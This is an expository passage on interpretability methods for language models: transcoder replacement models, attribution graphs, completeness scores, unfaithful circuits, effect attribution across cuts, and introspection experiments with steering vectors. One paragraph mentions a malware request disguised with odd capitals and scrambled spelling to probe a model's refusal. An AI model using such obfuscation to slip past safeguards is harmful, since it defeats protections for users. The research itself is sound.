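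To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They record the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back, as an error-preserving edit does. They also freeze the *attention patterns*, the weights that determine how much each position reads from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's output exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder that predicted only zeros would also produce it, with the error term supplying every feed-forward output in full.

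The advantage of freezing is that the features now influence each other linearly. If a feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and a feature $t$ receives $w_{s\to t}$ from each unit of it, the connection has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the input to $t$, before the threshold, is the sum of all its incoming connections. For example, two features might contribute 1.0 and 3.0 to $t$ and an error node 0.5. The error then supplies a ninth of the input. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a researcher who follows the graph back to one has to stop there.

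### Pruning the graph

Around a hundred features may be active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the connections into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

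$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

If a feature supplies 40% of the input to a second feature, and the second supplies half the input to the answer, the first has an influence of 0.2 along that path. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other out both count as influential.

In one example, the prompt asks for the acronym of an invented organisation. The researchers pruned its graph to different sizes and calculated how much of the input to the important nodes came from the features and tokens still in the graph, with everything they had pruned counted as error:

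| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Share of input accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues call this share a completeness score. They calculate it by adding up connections in the graph, whereas Marks and colleagues define completeness in terms of ablation. A stricter score measures how much of the influence on the answer can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt without ending at an error. On a prompt that Ameisen and colleagues give as a representative example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 on the stricter measure. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The stricter scores are lower because a longer chain of steps has more chances to reach an error.

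### Do the graphs predict interventions?

The local replacement model matches the original by construction, so testing it requires changing something and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second. They also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the resulting differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

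The graph therefore predicts a feature's immediate effects fairly well but its distant effects poorly. The checks in the case studies are also lenient. The researchers usually changed a whole group of related features, looked for an effect in the right direction, and used the layer where the edit had the strongest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse. A graph could pass even if it were wrong about the size of an effect or which features in the group mattered.

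The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Frozen attention causes some of the failures. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes this answer, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

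Other failures come from reconstruction errors. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell why the model refused. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the prompts of interest are often unusual.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which other features suppress when the question mentions a familiar name. Explaining why the model confidently answers a question it should decline requires knowing what suppressed these "can't answer" features. The researchers found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires a good guess about which prompts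 to compare.

Each graph covers only one prompt, and combining graphs is difficult because features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They had more success with addition, where they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, feed features for sums that end in 5, while other features represent the approximate size of the answer. In this narrow domain, most of the connections made sense across prompts.

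### Matching the output by a different route

Even a replacement with no error might work differently from the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through different steps.

A cross-layer transcoder could make this mistake even on a small model with three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. The model's first feed-forward layer computes $h$, which is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Its second computes $y$, which is 1 if $h$ and $c$ are both 1. A transcoder could reproduce both outputs with two features that read the first layer's input. One is active when $a$ and $b$ are 1 and writes $h$ to the first layer's output. The other is active when all three inputs are 1 and writes $y$ directly to the second layer's output.

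The reconstruction is perfect on all eight possible inputs, but $y$ no longer depends on $h$. If a researcher sets all three inputs to 1 and then forces $h$ to 0, the original model's output changes to 0, while the replacement's stays at 1.

Training can favour such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty for a feature in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder is proportional to $\tanh(c\,\|W\|\,a)$, where $a$ is now the feature's strength, $\|W\|$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined together, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c = 1$ and four consecutive layers each write the same vector of length 1. Four features of strength 1, one per layer, have a combined penalty of $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$. A single feature of strength 1 that writes to all four layers has a joined decoder of length $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. The single feature has a much lower penalty even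 if each layer of the original model depends on the one before.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder trained on a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The transcoder produced the correct output but misrepresented how the model computed it, replacing several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations.

It is less clear whether this happens often in language models. Ameisen and colleagues describe a suggestive case where a model has to name Copenhagen's country, by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. Separate transcoders for each layer show a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and little is lost if the seven steps only amplify the same signal. But the separate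 transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

### Dividing an effect across a complete cut

Saying that a set of features accounts for 70% of an effect requires dividing the effect into parts that add up to 100%. Adding the contributions of features from different layers doesn't work, because an early feature may act through a later one, and the sum then counts the same effect twice.

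A *complete cut* avoids this. It is a set of places in the network that every route from the cause to the output crosses exactly once. The residual stream after a given layer, at all token positions, is one. The output of a single feed-forward layer is not a complete cut, because information can bypass it along the residual stream.

Suppose an experimenter adds a steering vector with strength $\alpha$ at an early layer. At a later cut, the activation is the sum of a constant, the features $f_i$ times their directions, and the error $e$. The chain rule of calculus then divides the effect of a small change in strength exactly:

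$$\frac{dm}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{df_i}{d\alpha} \;+\; \nabla_e m \cdot \frac{de}{d\alpha},$$

where the sum runs over the features at every token position. For a large change, one adds up the contributions over many small steps from zero to the full strength.

For example, suppose a strong injection raises the measure by 4. At an early cut, features might contribute 3 and the error 1. At a later cut, different features might also contribute 3 and the error 1. Adding the features from both cuts would give 6, which is more than the whole effect, whereas adding the features and error at either cut gives the correct total of 4. At each cut, the features account for three quarters of the effect.

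*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly divides the effect of a steering vector among features. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 27B at layer 37, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes said yes, but never when they had added nothing. Using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, they found *gate* features in layers 45 to 61 that promote the answer "No". Other features, which the paper calls *evidence carriers*, respond to the added vector and suppress the gates. These are most common just after the injection.

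Dividing the effect among the feed-forward layers showed that layer 45 was the most important, with an early contribution from layers 38 and 39. For the concept "bread", some features at the injection layer concerned food and others were unrelated to it. Both kinds fed into evidence carriers, and the paths converged on one dominant gate in layer 45.

Interventions give a rough idea of how much of the behaviour the gates account for. With an injected vector, the model reported detecting something in 39.5% of trials. When the researchers returned the top-ranked gates to their values without an injection, the rate fell to 10.1%, about a quarter of the original. When they copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the rate reached 25.1%, about 64% of the original. Together, these results show that the gates account for much of the effect and that other routes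 contribute. Neither number is exactly a faithfulness or completeness score, because the rest of the model was still running.

The evidence carriers are much harder to summarise because there are hundreds of thousands of them, and ablating the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. Ablating all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, both for concepts the model usually detected and for ones it usually missed. A circuit that included them all might be faithful, but it would be too large for anyone to understand. It would also explain how Gemma responds to an artificial vector, but the same features may have a different role on ordinary text.

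### Attention, neurons and weights

Explaining attention requires an account of why one position reads from another. Before normalisation, an attention head scores a pair of positions by combining their activations, $x_q$ at the position that reads and $x_k$ at the position it might read from:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W x_k ,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If each activation is a sum of features, with strengths $f_i$ and $g_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score contains a term $f_i\, g_j\, d_i^{\top} W d_j$ for every pair of features. In the example about Aunt Sally, one would expect a large term for a pair such as "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

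Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one from each token position, but note that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a single head could have about 55,000 pairs for each pair of positions. Several heads may also work together on one job, in which case no single head's pairs would make sense alone. The researchers think new dictionaries or replacements for the attention layers could make the task manageable, though these would have reconstruction errors of their own.

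Another option is to build circuits from the model's own neurons instead of learned features. *Circuit Tracing* notes that its method also works with neurons, which have no reconstruction error, though transcoders did better on all of its measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims in its title that circuits need relatively few neurons. If this holds in general, Marks and colleagues may have needed 1,500 neurons to account for half of a simple grammatical behaviour partly because of their search method or their choice of neurons. A neuron circuit can still be hard to interpret when each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

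Researchers can also train a model to have simpler circuits, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Most of the weights in a weight-sparse transformer are zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others and a researcher can follow the connections directly. The circuits are part of the model itself, so there is no replacement model that might be unfaithful to it. But they explain a model trained specifically for this purpose. To learn about an existing model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers would have to show that it solves the task in the same way, which again requires intervening on both models and comparing the results.

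Parameter decomposition keeps the existing model and divides up its weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n ,$$

and looks for a division in which each input needs only a few of them. Because the parts add up to the original weights, there is no reconstruction error when all of them are present. An explanation of a particular answer would list the parts that the model needs for it. To check the list, a researcher has to remove the other parts and see whether the answer changes, so the result again depends on what takes their place and on which prompts the researcher tries.
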